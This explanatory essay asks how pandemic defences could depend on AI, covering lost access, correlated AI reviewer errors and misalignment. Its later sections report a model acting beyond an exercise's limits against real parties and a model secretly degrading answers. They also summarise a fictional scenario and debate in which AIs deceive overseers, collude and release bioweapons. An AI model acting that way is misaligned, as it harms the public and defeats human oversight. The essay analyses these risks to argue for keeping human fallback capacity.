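Google Flu Trends shows what can happen when people keep an independent way to check an automated system. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate the spread of flu in the United States from people's searches. The method was simple by today's standards. Google compared the 50 million most common searches with official flu figures from 2003 to 2007 and chose the 45 that matched best. The estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures, which count visits for flu-like illness to a network of doctors.

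A few months later, the system missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Google corrected it using official data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic, but in the winter of 2012–13 it badly overestimated flu. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that it put flu-like illness at 10.6% of doctor visits at the peak, when the official figure was 6.1%. Over the whole season, its estimate of illness above the normal level was 2.7 times the official one. It also put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, and Google adjusted it again for the next winter.

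People could see these errors because doctors were still reporting cases. If health agencies had shut down the older system to save money, the 10.6% would have looked like a severe flu season, and Google would have had no data to correct its model with. Olson and colleagues concluded that search data could not replace clinical and laboratory surveillance.

Reviewers needed both the official figures and the right way to compare Google's flu estimates with them. In 2012–13 the estimates were far too high, but they rose and fell almost in step with the official figures (an R² of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Google had used this kind of comparison to develop the system, and a reviewer who relied on it alone would have concluded that the system was working well.

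The errors perhaps damaged the system's reputation more than they should have. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the most widely cited criticism followed an unusually bad season. Google ended the service in 2015 without giving a reason. Official surveillance had continued throughout, so health agencies didn't have to rebuild anything when the service closed.

### Can trials and other AIs do the checking?

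An optimist might reply that society has never needed to understand its medicines. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796 without knowing what a virus was. Trials measure what a product does, regardless of who or what designed it. For example, GBP511 is a computer-designed vaccine against the same group of coronaviruses as pEVAC-PS. An ordinary trial is comparing it with Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in about 368 adults, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026). If human experts are scarce, other AI systems could review the design, choose the tests and look for gaps.

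This is mostly right about trials. They would catch many of the worst failures, such as a vaccine that didn't work or often made people ill, and a country that kept its trial sites would keep its most important protection. But trials are slow. The GBP511 trial began in January 2026 and should have results by 2028. Officials can speed up trials in an emergency, but they can't run one for every design an AI proposes, so someone has to choose which few to test.

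Small trials also miss rare harms. A serious reaction that affects one person in 50 has a 45% chance of not appearing among 39 people. Even if all 368 people in the GBP511 trial received the new vaccine, a reaction that affects one in 1,000 would have a more than two-thirds chance of not appearing. Larger trials help, but some harms appear only months later, or when a vaccinated person catches the disease. Experts who understand a vaccine's design can sometimes predict these problems and watch for them.

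AI reviewers could fill some of this gap, and they can be good at routine work. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI's assessments of answers to patients' questions about surgery came close to matching doctors' assessments. However, this doesn't show that an AI can catch what another AI has missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer did this more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

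Buying an AI reviewer from a different company may help less than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of AI judge made by other companies and found that the two types tended to make the same mistakes, even when the researchers used each company's more advanced version. These studies cover exam questions and grading rather than vaccine design, where models may share fewer errors. But unless someone measures the overlap, an agency that uses a second AI won't know whether it is getting the 13% in the earlier example or closer to 36%.

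Measuring it requires people who can recognise a flaw without help from either AI. The researchers who tested the AI judge of surgical answers knew it was accurate because doctors had assessed the same answers. An agency could use AI reviewers for most of its work and still employ a few experts to check a sample, just as doctors' reports provided a check on Google Flu Trends. Without those experts, the agency could not tell whether two AIs that agreed about a vaccine were right.

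## How could AI become unavailable during an outbreak?

A health agency could lose its AI through a government order, a border restriction, a safety filter, a supplier's decision, a technical fault or a cyberattack. Each of these has already cut people off from AI, or from other software that health services need, for a few hours to several months. Most of these interruptions affected one supplier at a time, so users with an alternative could switch. But in 2025 a network fault blocked both ChatGPT and its rival Claude, and in June 2026 US government restrictions covered the newest models of two competing companies at once.

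### Five weeks without Claude

In December 2025, the US health department, HHS, gave its workforce access to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic and the Defense Department then had a dispute unrelated to health. The company wanted safeguards against the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department did not want these limits. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

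Less than an hour after Trump posted the order on social media, AI leaders across HHS received notice that the department would disable Claude, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows'* (2026). Thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. An unnamed HHS leader told The Hill that some people lost code they were working on. The following Monday, HHS emailed staff that they could no longer log in.

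Some of this haste was HHS's own choice. Trump's post gave agencies six months to phase out Claude, and NASA planned to use that time. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that HHS switched Claude off before asking its divisions where they depended on Anthropic and what they could use instead.

The FDA had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts when its parent department, HHS, told employees to stop using Claude. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, one FDA employee predicted that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee thought nothing could replace Claude for reviewing studies or writing statistical code, and doubted that Google's Gemini could analyse complex study reports as well as Claude. This was one anonymous person's forecast at the time, and nobody seems to have measured the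 actual loss.

HHS staff still had ChatGPT and Gemini. The FDA's assistant, Elsa, also kept working. The FDA had built Elsa on Claude, but by then Elsa also offered Gemini, which the agency announced would become the main model. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* warned that losing Claude could hinder the FDA's efforts to speed up drug reviews. The article gave no evidence of delays, and HHS hadn't answered Fierce Biotech's questions about the effect on the FDA's work.

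Federal workers regained access through a court order. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban while Anthropic's lawsuit continued, but she gave the government seven days to appeal before her order took effect. *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reports that by 6 April workers were hearing they could log in again. HHS staff had been without Claude for about five weeks. They got back their earlier conversations and data, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*, so at least some of the work they thought was lost had survived.

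In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government's measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)). But in September another court was still considering a separate decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a senior Pentagon official insisted that the label still applied.

In October, HHS announced a temporary contract with Anthropic without inviting other companies to compete, on the grounds that only Claude could meet its needs. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government purchasing at George Washington University, saw this as an apparent admission of dependence (FedScoop, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). She also thought the department's list of needs described fairly general chatbot services, which other companies sell.

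Tillipman was talking about dependence on one supplier. The five weeks in spring show that HHS could lose its preferred AI and keep working with others, though work and morale suffered somewhat. Its staff never had to work without any AI, so those weeks don't show whether they could have.

### A ban on foreign users that hit everyone

In a second government order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws hackers might exploit.

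The restrictions lasted 18 days. Fable 5 then returned for everyone, but Mythos 5, the more powerful model, returned only for selected US-based organisations approved by the government. A foreign health ministry that had planned to use Mythos 5 would still have had no access to it.

The ban probably did little harm, because nobody could have come to rely on a model within days. Anthropic's older models also stayed available, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*. Banning a model that vaccine designers had used for years would be more serious. If a team couldn't work without the model, an 18-day ban would use up more than half the time that CEPI's timetable allows for designing a vaccine and making the first batches. The same ban during clinical trials might hardly affect the designers.

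A ban based on nationality could also divide a team. Outbreak investigations often include people from several countries, and an American laboratory might have to bar some of its own scientists from using an AI that their colleagues could still use.

Some users never get access to AI services. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic blocks people in certain regions, and that some of those it recently accused of misusing Claude for biology had got around these controls. Laboratories in a blocked region can't include the service in their emergency plans.

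Governments may be more likely to restrict exports during a pandemic. In 2020, many limited exports of masks and other medical supplies. They might also restrict foreign access to AI if there wasn't enough computing power to meet demand, or if they suspected that somebody had used AI to create the pathogen.

### Filters that block virologists

Safety filters can make AI less useful to people working on an outbreak while everyone else uses it normally. Anthropic thinks Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request. If they detect restricted biology, they pass the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

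Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose broad filters because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Narrow filters are also hard to write. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a request for help can look like a request for help with a weapon.

In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules that guide the classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and health professionals doing clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research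 or drug development.

The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to what outbreak scientists experience. If 1,000 requests went to the weaker model before the change, about 150 still would afterwards, and those would include most of what a virologist wants to ask.

People who aren't asking about virology can also trigger the filters. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1. An analyst asking for a summary of case numbers might trigger a filter by attaching a report that describes the virus in detail. The conversation would then continue with the weaker model, and switching back might trigger the filter again.

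People who chat with Claude see a notice when this happens and usually still get an answer. Software that connects directly to Fable 5 switches models only if its developers have arranged it. Otherwise, the request stops. A surveillance system without that arrangement could work well for months on reports of flu and food poisoning, then fail when the reports began to describe a dangerous new virus.

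Scientists can now apply for exemptions through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. Claude Science, Anthropic's laboratory software, has the same filters as its other products, but Anthropic offers vetted research organisations expanded access. Anthropic updated its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 in the autumn but still advised against using either model for professional biology.

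OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with good aims, and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Applicants for its trusted access must prove who they are, where they work and why they need the model, and an incomplete application can delay or prevent approval. A laboratory that had never needed this access before an outbreak might spend the first days applying for it, while one that already had approval could start work immediately.

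### Suppliers that withdraw access

Approved users can later lose access. OpenAI's biodefence plan, which covers the partners in Rosalind Biodefense, includes the ability to "narrow or revoke access as circumstances change". OpenAI might have good reason to do this, for example if somebody stole a partner's password or a partner started doing dangerous work. But the plan includes no guarantee of notice or a right to appeal, though individual contracts might, and it doesn't cover what would happen if OpenAI withdrew access during an outbreak.

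Anthropic has already cut off working scientists from Claude. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases. Some involved possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Anthropic banned the accounts, though Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company as saying it was not asserting that the scientists "intended harm". Reports of the bans give no end date.

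This shows that a company will ban a scientist without concluding that they meant harm. It isn't evidence that companies ban honest laboratories, because the users had tried to hide the purpose of their research. But outbreak research could easily arouse suspicion, since it may involve an unknown virus, questions about how it spreads and a user in a hurry. A phone call might be enough to reverse a mistaken ban, but only if someone at the company answered.

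AI help may also get worse without users noticing. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out, its 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI without telling users. Researchers and developers objected strongly. Anthropic's help page now lists such requests among those that should visibly switch to another model. The hidden restriction didn't apply to biology, but a vaccine team that unknowingly received worse answers would be worse off than one with no AI, because it would have no reason to look for help elsewhere.

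### Outages and attacks

Technical faults cut off access to AI more often than any of these decisions, but usually for less time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and a delay of that length would do little harm to most steps in a pandemic response.

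A fault on the user's own computers can last longer. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals in several countries postponed operations and lost access to patient records. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Six days later, the company reported that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

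Cyberattacks have done the most lasting damage. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for several large London hospitals. At first Synnovis could do only a fraction of its usual blood tests, and restoring its systems took months. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations.

A cyberattack has also interrupted vaccine production. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through the computers of Merck, an American drug company. A month later, Merck still hadn't resumed making the bulk ingredients for its products. It had to borrow doses of Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus, from a US government stockpile.

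None of the attacks was on an AI system. Staff at Synnovis and Merck still knew how to do the work but didn't have the machines to do it at the usual scale. Skill alone may therefore not be enough for people to take over from AI. An attack that cut off a laboratory's AI would probably also cut off its sample records and ordinary analysis software, so a team that had practised working without AI, but not without those other systems, might be unprepared.

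### Would a second supplier help?

The simplest protection is to have another company's model ready, which worked well for some agencies after the ban on Claude. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been using Anthropic's products to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they moved to alternatives easily. The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several companies' models, so it could remove Claude and keep the chatbot. But NASA had one chatbot based on Claude and was planning another, with no obvious replacement for either.

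Switching to another model is easy for a software engineer, who can run the new model's code and see whether it works. It would be harder for outbreak analysts, who might have learned over a year which kinds of report one model misreads and would then have to learn another model's weaknesses during an emergency. They could reduce this problem by using both models regularly, which would cost more but also show them where the two disagree.

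Agencies may not know which supplier they depend on. FedScoop examined lists of AI uses from 20 federal agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's list mentioned neither, despite its 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs investigated possible cyberattacks with a product from Andesite AI that used Claude and ran on Amazon's cloud. An agency could buy products from two different companies and have both stop working on the same day because they contained the same model.

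Even a small shared cause of failure can greatly increase the time that two AI suppliers are down together. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause that affects both, such as a fault at Cloudflare, they will be down together for more than nine hours a year.

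Government action is a more worrying shared cause because it lasts longer. In late June 2026, while Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request. AP describes the limit as temporary. Both companies still sold older models, so an agency could have used good AI, but switching from one company to the other wouldn't have given it the best. If a government believed that AI had helped someone create a pandemic, it might restrict every company's biology models at once, including older ones.

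### Models on an agency's own computers

An open-weight model protects against some of the failures that would also cut off a second supplier. Its developer publishes the trained model, and anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers. The developer can't take that copy back or see what users ask it, and the model works without an internet connection.

| What goes wrong | Does another supplier's model help? | Does a downloaded open-weight model help? |
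|---|---|---|
| A government bans one AI company | Yes | Yes |
| A government restricts all advanced biology models | No | Only if the order leaves it out |
| A country stops foreigners using its AI | Only if the supplier is in another country | Yes |
| Filters block virology | Perhaps, but other companies have filters too | Yes, if the model knows enough virology |
| A supplier bans the laboratory | Yes, if another will accept it | Yes |
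| A shared network or cloud service fails | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Hackers disable the laboratory's computers | Only from unaffected computers | Only with a separate, protected copy |

Scientists can already download some of the tools for designing vaccines, such as the protein design programs RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, and run them without asking permission. These tools do a narrower job than Claude or ChatGPT, but one that matters in an outbreak.

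Developers of other biology models may have dealt with the risk of misuse by leaving out some training data. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, but its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. If a laboratory kept a copy as a backup, no supplier could withdraw or filter it, but the model would be weak on the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic. The laboratory could train it further on viral data, though this would require specialists and might create the danger the developers wanted to avoid.

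A downloaded model also needs upkeep. The agency has to own or rent suitable computers, employ people who can run them, and replace the model as better ones appear. A copy that nobody has run for two years may not work with the agency's current software. Because the model runs on the agency's own machines, an attack like the one on Synnovis could disable it along with the agency's other systems.

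Neither remedy would help if the agency had stopped trusting AI in general, since the replacement would be another AI.

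## What changes if the AI is misaligned?

Misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its developers and users didn't intend, could be harder to notice than losing access to the AI. A misaligned AI could seem reliable while producing flawed vaccine designs or outbreak warnings. If people could still respond to a pandemic without the AI, they would have a fallback once they found the faults, and could more easily switch it off if they suspected a problem but couldn't prove it. Nobody has caught a misaligned AI sabotaging a pandemic response, so part of the case for preparing is conjecture.

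### The argument in four premises

The worry depends on four premises:

1. AI designed the defences against a pandemic, or runs them.
2. The AI is misaligned.
3. People can't find the flaws in its work.
4. People can't respond without it.

If all four are true, the defences may fail in the very emergency that people built them for.

A misaligned AI might still design vaccines that work. If training left it with the unintended aim of scoring well on laboratory tests, it would design vaccines that score well, and many of those would also protect people. The danger is greater if the AI's aims conflict with human control, because it might then gain from a failed response, or might even have caused the outbreak.

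A misaligned AI's failures could also be worse timed than ordinary faults. An AI service that is down 1% of the time has about a 1% chance of being down on the day a new virus appears. A misaligned AI could work well through years of small outbreaks and fail in a large one, because only the large one gives it something to gain. A good record would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a refrigerator or a sequencing machine.

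The first premise is only partly true today, because people still choose among AI's suggestions and test the results.

Some evidence supports the second premise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The incident shows that a leading model can ignore the limits of a task, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would spoil a vaccine.

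Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, however, the report rates catastrophic harm from it as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company's reassurance therefore depends more on the misalignment being absent than on mitigation. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

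Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

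If they are right, this reassurance will weaken as models improve. Better tests could provide reassurance instead, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. A health agency would have no reliable estimate of how likely its AI was to be misaligned.

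The third premise is probably true of some flaws, such as side effects too rare to show up in a trial, but uncertain for others. Nobody has tested whether vaccine reviewers would find a flaw that a capable AI had tried to hide.

The fourth premise is probably false today in countries that already had strong vaccine programmes, but it could become true as staff who once worked without AI retire. Recovery could then be slow, as it was with the adenovirus vaccine.

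Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises as if they were independent could understate the overall risk, because heavy reliance on AI could make the first, third and fourth true together. For example, a country that leaves vaccine design to AI also gives its own designers less practice. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true, a figure invented for illustration, all four would be true about 6% of the time if they were independent, and 25% of the time if the first, third and fourth always went together. A country has more influence over some of these premises than others. It can keep employing people who know how to design and review vaccines, even if it can't do much to align a foreign company's AI.

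### The pandemic in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a fictional scenario about superhuman AI that includes an extreme version of this problem. In one ending, an American company called OpenBrain races against a Chinese rival and wrongly believes its AI is aligned. The two countries' AIs make a deal, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 comes to control much of the economy. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities, and almost everyone dies.

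All four premises are true in this story. The AI that people would need to design a vaccine is the one that attacked them, and they have no other way to respond. A story isn't evidence that such an attack will happen, and Kokotajlo has said its writers didn't expect AI to advance quite that fast.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings with sensors, air filters and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air.

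He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that immediately told people they were infected could cut it another threefold, and strengthening the airways' immune defences by a further factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, near the top of his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold.

Buterin thinks this would be enough to stop even measles. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring the number below one and the outbreak would shrink. A tenfold cut would leave it at 1.5, and measles would still spread. His claim therefore holds only in the upper half of his range, and the figures behind it are rough guesses.

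Buterin also sets three conditions for defence to succeed. Local authorities must run physical security, including defences against disease, and the attacking AI must not control all of those authorities. The AI must not be able to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not be met, depending on what governments choose over the next few years, and he calls his arguments speculative.

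### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point. He accepts that a company with a friendly AI could defeat any particular attack, including a biological one, if it prepared carefully, but he doubts that such a company would exist. By 2029 in his scenario, the leading companies have probably merged with their rivals or driven them out of business, so only misaligned AIs are left to build the defences. He challenged Buterin to write a competing scenario showing how the defences would come about.

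Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. He argued that AI would produce all the defensive technology, and that the best AIs would be allied with each other. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

Another researcher, Tom Davidson, thought people might notice. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about whether the omission showed bad intent or an ordinary difference of opinion.

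Lukas Finnveden then argued that the check could have a substantial effect if everyone at the company supported it, and Kokotajlo partly conceded the point. Kokotajlo had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted their AI and a few junior employees were worried. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the leaders would become suspicious early enough. Davidson thought it unlikely that a company would make this much effort.

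His check also depends on experts who can form their own ideas. A country whose vaccine designers had all retired couldn't write the second list. If a country still had designers but they had learned their work from the same AI, their list might look much like the AI's, and the comparison would reveal little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, hadn't read Buterin's essay but doubted that people build defences before they need them. He pointed out that even COVID-19 hadn't led to massive investment in defences that people could deploy quickly. The American cuts to vaccine programmes and biosecurity staff lend some support to his doubt. Buterin may be right that the technology is feasible but too optimistic about whether anyone would install it.

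### Deciding whether to switch the AI off

OpenBrain's leaders have a chance to stop using their AI before any of this happens. Some of the company's researchers suspect the AI is misaligned, but their evidence is inconclusive and the Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI.

A health agency could face a similar choice during an outbreak if it had some reason to think that the AI designing its vaccines was misaligned. Suppose that leaving a misaligned AI running would cause 100 units of harm, such as deaths from a faulty vaccine, while leaving an aligned AI running would add none. Switching the AI off would cause 40 units of harm whether or not it was misaligned, because people would respond more slowly without it.

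If *p* is the chance that the AI is misaligned, leaving it on has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, which is more than 40 only when *p* is above 40%. An agency that saw a 30% chance of misalignment would therefore do better, on average, to leave the AI running.

If the agency has kept enough skilled staff and working laboratories to reduce the loss from responding without AI to 10 units, switching the AI off is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is misaligned exceeds 10%. In general, the threshold is the loss from responding without the AI divided by the loss from leaving a misaligned one running.

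| Chance of misalignment | Expected cost of leaving the AI on | Better choice if responding without it costs 40 | Better choice if responding without it costs 10 | Harm avoided by the stronger capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | Leave on | Leave on | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | Leave on | Switch off | 10 |
| 30% | 30 | Leave on | Switch off | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | Switch off | Switch off | 30 |

If there is a 5% chance that the AI is misaligned, the stronger human capacity makes no difference, because the agency would leave the AI on anyway. At 20% or 30%, the agency would turn the AI off only if it had the stronger capacity. At 50%, it would turn the AI off either way, but the stronger capacity would make doing so much less harmful.

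A government would have to pay for this capacity years before it knew how much it would distrust the AI. If it expected a 10% chance of facing the 50% case and a 90% chance of facing the 5% case, the capacity would prevent 3 units of harm on average. On this calculation alone, the government should spend no more than the equivalent of 3 units. But the capacity is worth more than this, because the same staff and laboratories would also help if the agency lost access to a trustworthy AI.

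A low threshold is especially useful because the evidence is likely to be weak. An agency might conclude from a few odd results that the chance of misalignment was 15%, but probably not that it was above 40%. If it switched the AI off at 15%, it would be wrong 85% of the time. Over 100 such cases, the total loss would be 1,000 units from switching the AI off and 1,500 from leaving it on, so switching it off would still be the better choice if the agency could tolerate the false alarms.

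The calculation assumes that the agency can switch the AI off and that its backup plan is sound. If the same AI had designed the backup vaccine or written the emergency procedures, responding without it could go far worse than planned. The agency might also have a less disruptive option than switching everything off. It could stop using the AI's vaccine designs but let it continue translating news articles, which analysts can check against another translation.

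The threshold also depends on when the agency decides. Between outbreaks, an agency might lose only 2 units by doing without AI, because slower work would harm few people. If a misaligned AI could still do 100 units of damage in the next outbreak, the threshold would fall to 2%. An agency should therefore investigate its doubts about an AI as soon as they arise, because giving up the AI during an outbreak would do much more harm.

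### Could people defend themselves against a more capable AI?

A human reserve might be too weak to matter. Demski thinks that a superintelligent AI would find a better way to kill people than any they could anticipate. Kokotajlo similarly argues that even if France protected its electricity grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

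A few vaccine plants with experienced staff wouldn't stop an AI powerful enough to overpower a country. But an AI could be misaligned long before it had that much power, and Jurkovic and colleagues think current models pose little risk mainly because the models' abilities are limited. A human reserve would be most useful in the period when AI was good enough for health agencies to rely on but not strong enough to defeat them. Nobody knows how long this period will last. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defences.

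Buterin adds that a defence doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If an attack had a high chance of even partly failing, an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk it. Kokotajlo agrees that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, but still thinks humanity's position would be grim. Buterin's argument works best for an AI with a lot to lose, and wouldn't help against one that expected people to shut it down anyway.

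Rival AIs could improve people's chances. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up to AI 2027, describes a world in which two companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, which it presents as a continuation of the close competition between AI companies at the start of 2026. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that he would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expected that aligning it would put that company more than three months behind.

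Davidson was less worried about a lag. He thought that an AI would need years either to build physical defences or to take over the world, so a friendly AI could be six months behind and still help.

If all the leading AIs were misaligned, Finnveden thought they would probably cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by exposing the others in return for a deal with humans, who could use the law to make their promises credible. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answered that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligent AI or check that it was genuine. There is no direct evidence on this, but current models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason not to treat a second AI as a fully independent safeguard.

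A health agency would also need to know which AI to believe. If one AI approved a vaccine and another reported a dangerous flaw, human experts could look for the flaw or design an experiment to test for it. Without them, the agency would have to trust one of the AIs or wait for a trial that might be too small to reveal the flaw.

Physical protections avoid much of this problem. A respirator filters the air regardless of who designed it, and a technician can check it in minutes by measuring how many particles get through. Filter material that passes this test is unlikely to fail in an outbreak, whereas a vaccine could have a rare or delayed side effect that its trials miss.

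The protection is less reliable if it depends on software. Networked computers control the ventilation in many large buildings, and a misaligned AI in charge of those computers could interfere with the airflow. Staff would need a way to run the fans by hand. Buterin also proposes sensors and continuous genetic sequencing, which people would have to check much as they check other software for finding outbreaks.

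Buterin would rather make everyone harder to harm than have a central authority watch for attackers, because a powerful AI could take over the central system. Kokotajlo thinks protecting everyone is sometimes impractical. He points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. Protecting everyone is more practical against disease, and cities already do it by treating their drinking water. But respirators protect people only while they wear them, so to know when to hand them out, a country would still need surveillance it could trust.

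## What can people achieve without AI, and how much does AI add?

People eradicated smallpox, stopped SARS without a vaccine and produced a COVID-19 vaccine in less than a year, all without today's AI. AI can now speed up vaccine design and much of the desk work in an outbreak. But designing a vaccine was already quick for familiar kinds of virus. Trials, manufacturing and finding patients take most of the time, and there is less evidence that AI helps with those. The best argument for relying on AI anyway is that an outbreak can grow so fast that saving even a few weeks would prevent a large share of infections.

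### Three responses before today's AI

In 1967, when the WHO stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. At first the campaign tried to vaccinate almost everyone. In December 1966, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced an outbreak with too little vaccine, so he asked missionaries to report cases by radio, marked them on a map and vaccinated the people around each patient. This method, ring vaccination, needed less vaccine and stopped the outbreak, and the WHO later used it in other countries.

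Ring vaccination works only if someone finds the patients quickly. In India, health workers went house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. They kept their records on paper, and computers played almost no part in the fieldwork.

Smallpox was an unusually easy target, though. Its rash was hard to mistake, people rarely spread it before they felt ill, and no animal carried it. The vaccine already existed and could protect someone even a few days after exposure.

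SARS was a new disease with no vaccine or proven treatment. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003 and declared the outbreak contained on 5 July, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. Hospitals isolated patients, health workers traced their contacts, and governments quarantined people who might be infected. Eleven laboratories shared their findings through daily phone calls and a secure website, and identified the virus in about a month. They used ordinary software to assemble its genome.

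This worked largely because most SARS patients weren't very infectious until they were seriously ill, often in hospital. People with COVID-19 can infect others before they have symptoms, and the same methods slowed its spread in many countries but didn't stop it worldwide.

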